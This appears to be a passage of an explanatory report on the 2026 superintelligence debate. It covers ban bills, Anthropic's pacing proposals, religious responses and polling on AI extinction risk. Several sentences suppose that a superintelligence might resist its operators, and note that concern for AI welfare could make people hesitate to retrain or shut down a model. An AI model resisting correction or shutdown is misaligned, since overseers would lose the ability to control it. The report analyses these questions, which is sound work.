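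Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then repeated the bill's main demands. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If its sponsors reintroduce it, opponents in the Senate can still delay it and Trump can veto it.

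### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

Casar seems to have seen the difficulty. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), then told an NPR podcast that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone might win some Republican support. He said the ban would last until people had better control of the situation. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he referred back to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

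The scope of Casar's ban depends almost entirely on how its key term is defined. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reserves the term for research that needs no human intervention. On that definition, the ban would not affect Anthropic's present work. Some companies use the term for any case in which AI helps to improve AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that developers have for years used old models to write code for new ones, so a ban on this broad definition would outlaw ordinary practice.

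Lawmakers could also choose a point in between, such as a limit on the share of research that AI may lead, but they would first need reliable figures. In October, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed making companies report that share, along with their rate of progress and their use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also suggested placing auditors inside companies, limiting how fast capabilities grow, and giving someone the power to stop dangerous experiments. These proposals are close to the requests in the July letter. The group acknowledged that hardware shortages or diminishing returns might prevent a runaway acceleration.

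### What Anthropic proposed

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned his September appeal into a plan for legislation. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

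The wait would slow laboratories relatively little in ordinary times but sharply during the kind of acceleration in research that Amodei fears. Suppose a laboratory produces a much stronger model every 180 days and can't begin the next one until the wait is over. Its cycle would stretch to between 240 and 270 days, a third to a half longer. If automation had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make it three to four times as long. However, older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait, which is an obvious gap in the rule.

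A month earlier, Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a weaker, confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

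The advocates had good reason to complain. The botnet that Amodei feared in September was at least 6 months away, and a judge could easily decide that the danger was not yet imminent. The draft also made the government prove that a model was dangerous, whereas Sanders and Casar would make the company get approval first. Amodei's November plan is closer to the advocates' position because it gives the government power over training itself.

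Congress has been considering AI inspections for longer than bans. Three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI (U.S. Senate, 2025). A newer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a formal legal basis and includes a role for independent verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*).

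### Britain's bill and Britain's principles

The British campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. But it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains.

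In a speech on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

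Burnham accepted much of the advocates' account of the problem but did not adopt ControlAI's proposed solution. His approach addresses the objection that one country can't usefully stop alone, but it would not restrict anything until governments agreed on principles and then wrote laws to enforce them.

### What would each proposal restrict?

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who could lift the restriction | Advocates' views |
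|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Unspecified; needs scientific consensus and public support | Organised by the Future of Life Institute |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, six precursor traits and, temporarily, advanced AI | Congress for the bans; the new department for the pause | Some laboratory staff support it; the Alliance for Secure AI wants something more measured |
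| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement, still undefined | Probably Congress | No text yet for anyone to endorse |
| Sobel's bill | Developing superintelligence | Parliament | ControlAI wrote it |
| Amodei's November plan | Risky training, and the use of new models to build their successors | Government | Several advocates find it too weak |
| Anthropic's October draft | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Safety advocates found it too weak |

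The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to what the Statement's signatories requested, but it leaves out their conditions for lifting the ban. Some advocates had feared a ban that nobody would ever lift. The ban is "permanent", but a later Congress could repeal it like any other law. Repeal would still need enough votes, however strong the scientific consensus had become.

Restrictions on data centres belong in a separate category, because a vote against a local data centre is not a vote on superintelligence. About 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to figures that Landes relays. Voters' main worries were again local. Sanders has tried to join the two causes. In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress protected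 the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence".

### Which proposals are overreactions?

Lawmakers can ask whether a narrower law would reduce the danger about as much while restricting much less, without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. This is more useful than asking how much restriction the danger justifies, because people who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too.

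By this standard, the precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill is an overreaction. It treats a model that can bluff at poker the same as one that can help build a biological weapon, and people could go to prison over either. Even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90%, covering the poker model adds no protection. A clause that set measurable limits on automated research, hacking and weapons design would keep nearly all the protection without restricting most existing products.

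The ban on superintelligence itself is harder to call an overreaction. If the definition required a system to far exceed human experts, the ban would not remove any product now on sale. Its main weakness is that it would bind only the United States until other countries agreed, so it might not work. Adding the Statement's two conditions would make the ban easier to lift if the science improved, with little loss of safety. The bill sets no limit on the length of the pause, which might be reasonable at six months but excessive at ten years.

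Casar's narrower ban could be sensible or absurd, depending on the definition he chooses. None of the proposals from Anthropic or the British government is an overreaction. Anthropic's October draft probably did too little, because by the time anyone could prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, the developer would already have built the model.

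## How have religious groups responded?

Several faith leaders signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but religious bodies' publications on AI have mostly concerned human dignity, work, children, weapons and the use of chatbots in ministry. Religious writers who discuss superintelligence tend to object to the ambition of building it and say much less about whether it would kill everyone. A group of American evangelicals has come closer to the advocates' position, while the investor Peter Thiel has accused the advocates of helping the Antichrist.

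Even after September 2026, AI was one concern among many. The National Council of Churches, whose 37 American denominations have about 30 million members, met in Philadelphia about five weeks after Coxon's resignation. Its governing board approved four statements, on religious freedom, a plan to livestream an execution, hardship in Cuba, and voting rights. Attendees discussed AI at breakfast, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), and the council plans a longer meeting on new technologies early in 2027.

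### The Pope's objection to the aim

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, or authoritative letter on Catholic teaching. He had signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on industrial labour, as The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost* notes. By choosing that date, Leo XIV placed AI alongside the Industrial Revolution.

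Leo compared the pursuit of AI to the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people try to build a tower to heaven to make themselves secure and powerful, and God stops them. Leo warned against a future that "excludes God and reduces the other to a means". He thought this was an old temptation that had taken a technical form. Tim Higgins quoted the passage in a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished.

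In Genesis, the builders of the Tower of Babel go wrong in what they want, and nothing suggests that the tower was unsafe. Comparing superintelligence to Babel would therefore apply even to a system that engineers could fully control. The Statement on Superintelligence would eventually allow such a system if scientists and the public agreed to it, but someone persuaded by the comparison might still oppose it.

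Leo also said that AI needed to be "disarmed", or "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". His fear here is of what people will do to one another with AI. That fits autonomous weapons and the extraction of personal data, both subjects of the encyclical, better than it fits MIRI's fear of a system that pursues its own goal against its makers' wishes.

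In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, starts from the belief that human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and an attraction to truth and beauty, which belong to the soul. He argues that a machine that processes data has none of these, however well it imitates them, so only people can bear moral responsibility. In his view, people who hand their most important decisions to a machine are relying on a "lifeless authority" that cannot answer for them. He concludes that nobody should develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable.

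Those two conditions are almost the same as the Statement's, but Benanti's reasoning differs. Advocates such as MIRI want to prevent a catastrophe. Benanti would also object to a superintelligence that governed everyone kindly, because people would no longer be running their own lives. His conditions don't fully protect against this, since scientists could agree that a system was controllable and the public could then vote to let it decide everything. He adds other limits that would help, such as never giving AI systems legal rights or the power to make lethal decisions.

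Benanti's account of the soul also gives no reason to think AI is safe. A machine may lack wisdom and still defeat people who have it, as Stockfish does at chess. Benanti does not claim otherwise, but a reader could easily take "it has no soul" to mean "it can't outwit us".

The American bishops have taken Leo's teaching to Congress. In September about 30 of them met for two and a half hours with technology experts from four companies, and more than a dozen then went to Capitol Hill, according to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). The bishops announced a task force on AI on 16 September, two days after President Trump's "hoax" posts. They asked for AI safeguards and for laws to protect children online. In 2025 they had asked for human oversight of weapons and employment decisions, and warned about data centres' use of water and power.

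Calls for human oversight can sound closer to the advocates' demands than they are. A law could require human approval of AI decisions in every workplace, such as having a manager approve the rejection of a job applicant. That law would do almost nothing to ensure that people could stop or correct a superintelligence, which would be more capable than its operators and might resist them.

### What Protestant bodies tell their members

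The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took up AI long before most others. In 2019 the research institute of its public-policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, published a 12-article statement of principles signed by more than 70 faith leaders. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* lists privacy, sexuality and public policy among the statement's subjects. In the last article, the signatories anticipated AI that would far surpass many human abilities, but denied that any machine could have the worth of a human being or take God's place as the creator of life.

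The signers also wrote that Christians "must not fear the future", because God is sovereign over history. If God decides how history ends, an AI company cannot end it by accident. Secular critics of the extinction argument don't have this reason to doubt it. But the belief does not by itself rule out strict regulation, because AI could do terrible harm without ending history, and Christians who hold this belief still try to prevent wars and epidemics.

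In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution on AI, which The Christian Post (2023) described as apparently the first official statement on the subject by any denomination. The resolution starts from the belief that people have value because they bear God's image, whatever they do or contribute to society. This answers the question of what people would be worth if superintelligent machines did everything better, but it does not address whether people would survive.

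In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders urged ministers to oppose deception, champion human dignity and remain above reproach in how they use AI, in Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Yaffee (2026) reports in *‘No machine bears the image of God’* that the Alabama Baptists' state mission board reminded believers in November that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God.

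The National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body, has paid more attention to legislation. It issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, and its earlier policy priorities included laws that uphold the dignity of every person and protect the most vulnerable. In 2025 it joined other faith leaders in opposing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, partly because AI was already changing schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. Its president, Walter Kim, wrote in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* in July 2026 that AI offers "transformational opportunities", but that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". He later told Higgins that AI raises the question "what does it mean to be human?" as well as questions about society.

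Other churches have started discussions without taking positions on superintelligence. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America released a theological paper to widen the conversation among its members (Potter, 2026, *ELCA releases paper on artificial intelligence considerations*). The AI Christian Partnership tried out its guidelines with ten churches from four denominations. Its founder, Chris Goswami, told Christian Today that the biggest pastoral task of the next two to five years may be supporting people whose jobs AI disrupts (*‘We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit’*).

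Ministers have to deal with whatever people bring to them, and someone who has lost a job or whose child confides in a chatbot needs help now. That probably explains much of the emphasis on immediate problems in these documents, so the fact that they don't mention extinction is weak evidence that their writers have considered the argument and rejected it.

### The letter to Trump and the advocates' grants

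In May 2025, about a dozen evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump asking him to set up an advisory council on AI. They included Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders; Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a national body of Hispanic evangelicals; and Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God. The leaders favoured rapid work on AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, but rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as quoted in Christianity Daily's *Evangelical Leaders Urge Trump to Form Council on AI’s Ethical Challenges*.

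This comes closer to the advocates' warning than anything in the denominational statements. Like the Future of Life Institute, the signers distinguished useful tools from uncontrollable superhuman machines. They also wrote about losing control of AI, which is the middle step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but they asked for much less than a ban.

Moore and Kim also signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome on 23 October 2025, a day after the Future of Life Institute released its own. The Rome signers, who included Kristine Torjesen of the faith and science group BioLogos, wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Their five principles were accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. A company could satisfy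 most of these with an honest, secure chatbot while working towards superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute wants religious groups to do more. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, with a deadline of 2 February 2026, offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in total. The institute chose 16 projects, most of them Christian.

Several of the grants fund work in other religions. A coalition of Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa plans to write a declaration of Islamic principles for AI. A project in India will seek a consensus statement reflecting Hinduism and Indian spirituality more broadly. A Reform Jewish project will teach rabbis about AI and its effects on social justice. In Utah, a Latter-day Saint group will hold a conference, work towards a "Magna Carta of AI" and start a multifaith council.

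Applicants had to name red lines that AI must never cross, but each group could choose its own. They could not spend the money on lobbying or political candidates. Only one of the eight subjects the institute suggested covered extinction and loss of control. The others included work, religious liberty, lonely people who rely on AI companions, and some technologists' wish to create an "AI god". None of the 16 published project summaries mentions extinction or superintelligence, although a Presbyterian project is meant to cover "existential questions" along with child safety.

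### Are advocates buying the churches?

The Dossier, a partisan newsletter that opposes groups linked to effective altruism, accuses them in *The Missionaries of AI Doom* of paying faith communities to promote their regulations. The article argues that secular utilitarians have little in common with churchgoers and want only their moral credibility, to "launder their agenda through the pulpit".

The grants offered in *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects* are connected to effective altruism. A website for the movement advertised them and listed "Building effective altruism" among the causes they served. Churches with no interest in the movement might reasonably have wanted to know this before applying.

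The Dossier also alleges that representatives of the Future of Life Institute distributed the evangelicals' letter to journalists, and that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, shared a panel with Moore a few days later at a conference the institute was sponsoring. If so, the advocates helped to publicise the letter and knew at least one of its signers, but this is not evidence that they wrote or paid for it. The grants in question came a year later, and the Southern Baptists had been writing about AI since 2019.

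Some of The Dossier's other evidence is weaker. It treats a letter in which 43 faith leaders opposed a federal override of state AI laws as serving the advocates' agenda, but the Senate had rejected a similar measure almost unanimously a few months earlier. It also claims that Gerrit Gong, a Latter-day Saint leader, presented effective altruism as the height of morality. Gong did say "We still need effective altruism", but he then asked for care and caution about AI's unforeseen consequences. He may have meant the words in their ordinary sense, and he did not mention superintelligence.

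The grants probably affect which religious leaders get heard more than they affect what those leaders believe. The institute told applicants to compare their plans with its own position on AI, so a pastor who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would have had little chance of funding. Lawmakers can learn from a declaration produced this way that some religious scholars hold a view, but not how common that view is among scholars of the same religion. Disclosing the funder would help lawmakers judge the declaration. The Institute for Security and Technology did this properly when it announced a programme to train pastors and imams, naming the funder in the title of *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

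### Anthropic and the Vatican

Anthropic courted religious thinkers much more secretly. In late summer 2025 Christopher Olah, a co-founder who studies how its models work internally, began looking for religious scholars who would discuss whether AI could be conscious. Dozens eventually came to private meetings, many under nondisclosure agreements. Elizabeth Dias of the New York Times interviewed Olah and 20 of the participants, and The Indian Express republished part of her account as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*.

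Olah wanted the scholars to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously and to help apply old moral traditions to the training of Anthropic's model, Claude. He reasoned that the world would be safer if models chose goodness. At dinner in April, Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, noticed that his hosts were talking about Claude "like a conscious being". Olah told Dias that he was "genuinely uncertain" whether Claude was conscious.

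The Vatican invited Anthropic to speak at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Olah saw an advance copy a few days before the launch and proposed withdrawing because of what Pope Leo had written about AI consciousness, according to *NYT*, a summary of Dias' report in the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo. Two participants told Dias that Olah and his team then privately urged the Pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. Leo did not change his position, and paragraph 99 of the encyclical still states that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and have no moral conscience. Anthropic declined to discuss the conversations, according to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?*

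The newsletter treats this as a billionaire trying to edit Catholic doctrine, but the published accounts show only that advisers were asked to keep an open mind, not that the Pope was asked to rewrite an encyclical. Still, Anthropic was lobbying, and it did so a few days before appearing beside the Pope as a responsible company. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who also spoke at the launch, wrote that some people welcomed Anthropic's presence as serious engagement while others feared corporate capture. Anthropic completed a $65 billion funding round days later, but the launch probably contributed little to it because investors negotiate such rounds over a longer period.

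In his speech, Olah admitted that laboratories, including his own, have incentives that can conflict with "doing the right thing". He said they needed critics who did not share those incentives. The nondisclosure agreements made it harder for some of the best-placed potential critics to speak.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction does not depend on whether AI is conscious. The dispute over consciousness matters more for how people could respond to a dangerous system. If Claude can suffer, retraining it or shutting it down might wrong it, and advocates of strict control would have to justify that. If it cannot, concern for its welfare could make people hesitate to stop it when they should. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called attempts to give AI "religious force" a "real safety issue".

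### The end times and Peter Thiel

Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, recently told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He was preaching on the biblical book of Revelation, and he thinks AI surveillance will play a powerful part in the disasters the book foretells. In roughly 50 years of preaching, he has heard more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including wars and the economy.

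Hutchinson nevertheless agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. He hopes AI will cure diseases, and he expects to be safe when the end comes. "That doesn't scare me," he told Higgins, "but it bothers me for the other people that aren't ready." His view is coherent, because someone who thinks God has already determined the catastrophe will want to prepare people for it and may see no point in a treaty to prevent it. Advocates therefore can't count on support from everyone who expects AI to bring disaster.

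Peter Thiel, the co-founder of the surveillance company Palantir, reads the same prophecies as a warning against the advocates. In September 2025 he began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco. The Washington Post obtained recordings, and AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reported that he called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the 17th or 18th century, but today would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", as quoted by Gizmodo. He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whose research Thiel had funded for years.

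People fear nuclear war, climate change and AI, and their usual political answer to dangers on that scale is "one-world governance", Thiel said in remarks quoted by Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*. He argues that a leader who talked constantly about Armageddon could use that fear to gain power over everyone. He connects this with a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which people are saying "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. In remarks quoted by Arc, he worries that frightened people would not look closely at the terms of such a peace. On this argument, campaigners for treaties and moratoria would unintentionally have built the institutions that this ruler needs.

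Thiel has developed the idea in two essays with Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. The essays draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian. In the second essay, from July 2026, Thiel and Wolfe point out that Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, brought up the same character in a 1988 lecture in New York. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reprinted the passage. By the time of the second essay, Thiel had reportedly extended the charge to Pope Leo, whose openness to regulating AI would, in his view, make him another unwitting helper of the Antichrist.

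Part of this is a reasonable objection to a worldwide ban, even without the theology. The inspectors needed to enforce a ban would be powerful, and a future government could misuse them. But a treaty with inspections falls far short of a world government, and countries could limit what the inspectors may see. Thiel also gives too little weight to the danger that a company or state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate the world without any treaty. The Future of Life Institute's request to religious groups repeatedly mentions that concentration of power.

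Fear of a real danger can help a tyrant as much as fear of an imaginary one, so Thiel could be right about the political danger of that fear even if Yudkowsky is right that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, but he doesn't conclude that Thiel is insincere. His better criticism is that the theory ends discussion, because nobody can negotiate the details of an AI law with someone who thinks the law serves the Antichrist. He also points out that Solovyov distrusted people who bent theology to political ends.

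Christian reactions to Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist have varied. When he repeated them in Rome in March 2026, the Catholic universities first associated with the event all denied official involvement, according to *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (Winfield, 2026). The theologian Massimo Faggioli called the visit "an operation hostile to the papacy", according to nss magazine. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow (2026) rejected Thiel's claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist. A columnist for the evangelical magazine WORLD was more sympathetic, agreeing in *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* that fear of other disasters makes people vulnerable to a man who promises safety. Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several denominations consider Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief, as Baker reports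 in *The Church of Silicon*.

### Is AI safety a substitute religion?

Many critics say that the advocates have a religion of their own. Like some religious movements, the advocates are a small group that foresees an event ending ordinary history in paradise or destruction, and they ask everyone else to change their lives before it comes. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* describes a "theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley that includes accelerationists and transhumanists (people who hope to overcome human limits, including death, through technology) as well as the people it calls doomers. The criticism would therefore apply to many of the advocates' opponents too.

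The resemblance doesn't prove that the warnings are false. Astronomers who saw a large asteroid coming would also be a small group predicting the end of the world and demanding sacrifices. They should be judged by whether they would change their minds if the asteroid's measured path changed.

The advocates do fairly well on that test in some respects and badly in others. Amodei changed his position on pacing in response to events, and advocates disagree openly about the odds of catastrophe without expelling one another. But their forecasts are so hard to disprove that someone who wanted to keep believing in catastrophe could do so for a long time. Communities built around the idea can also become closed and intense. The Zizians, a tiny fringe, are the worst case.

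The charge is partly right about how some advocates live and talk. It is a good reason to ask them in advance what evidence would change their minds, but not to ignore their arguments.

A Catholic can object to the worship of something people have made, but hardly to someone having a religion. Faggioli said of Thiel's outlook that if you expect salvation and immortality from technology, you have "made technology your god". That criticism applies to technologists who hope AI will abolish death, and perhaps to anyone who treats Claude as a being with a soul. It hardly applies to MIRI, which wants nobody to build superintelligence.

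### Do religious leaders speak for their members?

Evangelicals in the United States share their leaders' unease about AI. Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* reports a survey of 1,039 evangelicals, in which about seven in ten thought AI was dangerous and a similar share worried about the future because of it. While 25% viewed AI positively, 38% viewed it negatively and 28% were neutral. More than half still expected it to make workplaces more efficient. Respondents could have had extinction, fraud or children's chatbots in mind when they called AI dangerous, so the results are consistent with the evangelical letter to Trump but do not show support for it.

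Leaders and members differ more over using AI in religious life. The research company Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the following month. It found that 94% of pastors and 83% of practising Christians were concerned that AI might misinterpret Scripture, according to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*. About 10% of pastors wanted AI to identify the right interpretation when interpretations conflict, compared with 26% of practising Christians. In separate Barna research, about a third of practising Christians thought spiritual advice from AI could be as good as a pastor's.

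Pastors have a professional interest in that last question, which may explain some of the gap. They also use AI themselves. Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) reports that only 5% rejected it outright as a tool for interpreting difficult passages of Scripture, and Barna's Daniel Copeland worried that thousands of pastors would end up with the same quick answers. In The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself*, Barna's researchers conclude that Christians have become willing to use AI before settling on its place in the life of faith.

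These surveys measure how uneasy believers are about AI and how much they use it, but neither shows what they want governments to do about superintelligence. Hutchinson's congregation is more anxious about AI than about war, but its pastor wants America to keep building it. A pollster could use the distinction in the letter to Trump and ask churchgoers whether they would accept AI that cures diseases but prohibit machines smarter than people that nobody can control. Until someone does, the leaders who signed the letter can claim to speak for their members' worries, but not for their views on a ban.

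## Do warnings and attacks on them change public opinion?

Hearing the case that AI could kill everyone can make people more worried within an hour, and experiments suggest that it does not make them less worried about AI's present harms. The effect of the attacks on the advocates is much harder to determine. Republicans and Democrats gave different answers about AI in the autumn of 2026, but their views had been diverging for years before President Trump called the danger a hoax.

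### Does hearing the warning raise concern?

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken at the start and end of the event.

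For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges they chose, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

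The more people had already heard about the subject, the less the evening changed their minds. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to establish that experts react differently.

The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title may also be easier to persuade than people who don't.

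The study has other weaknesses. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what he hoped for. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their estimates, the average rise would fall from 6.4 points to about 4.4. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the effect may have faded.

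The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, had run similar studies in 2023 with news articles and videos instead of a lecture. It also found that more people named AI as a possible cause of human extinction after reading or watching them. These studies share the problem that people answered the second set of questions soon after seeing the material.

September 2026 was a much larger test, because most of the country heard the warnings at once. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. At the end of September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, Quinnipiac put the figure at 53%. Pessimism had therefore levelled off over the six months in which the warnings spread.

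The warnings may still have persuaded some people. Someone can become more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about the chatbot they use at work. In the same September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result for that question to show whether concern has risen.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

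Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Their *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

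This is better evidence than any comparison of polls over time because the groups saw different headlines by design. But participants read only a few headlines, and months of coverage could have effects that a short survey would miss.

Polls show no sign that warnings of extinction have reduced worry about AI's other effects. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. An Associated Press poll quoted by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Both worries grew while warnings of extinction were also spreading.

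In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. People express both worries when a poll lets them. In a survey published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

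### What did Americans believe in September 2026?

The most quoted figure of the month came from a Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About two-fifths of the 63% therefore saw only a moderate risk.

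People readily tell pollsters that humanity might come to an end. In an older poll, YouGov asked Americans which of nine things were at least somewhat likely to wipe out the human race. Nuclear weapons came first at 70%, while 44% chose AI and 25% chose an alien invasion. A high figure for AI therefore shows that most people find the idea believable, but many of them have probably not thought about it for long.

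Answers about what to do about AI development depended heavily on the options offered. Politico asked whether AI was already good enough and companies should pause its development to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. The pause got 48%, continued development got 31%, and the rest did not know. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted development to slow but not to end.

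Support for stopping thus looks much smaller when people can also choose an option between a halt and business as usual. The public was closer to the pacing Amodei favors than to the worldwide ban MIRI wants, although few respondents would have known the details of either. Requirements on companies were more popular than any particular speed of development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

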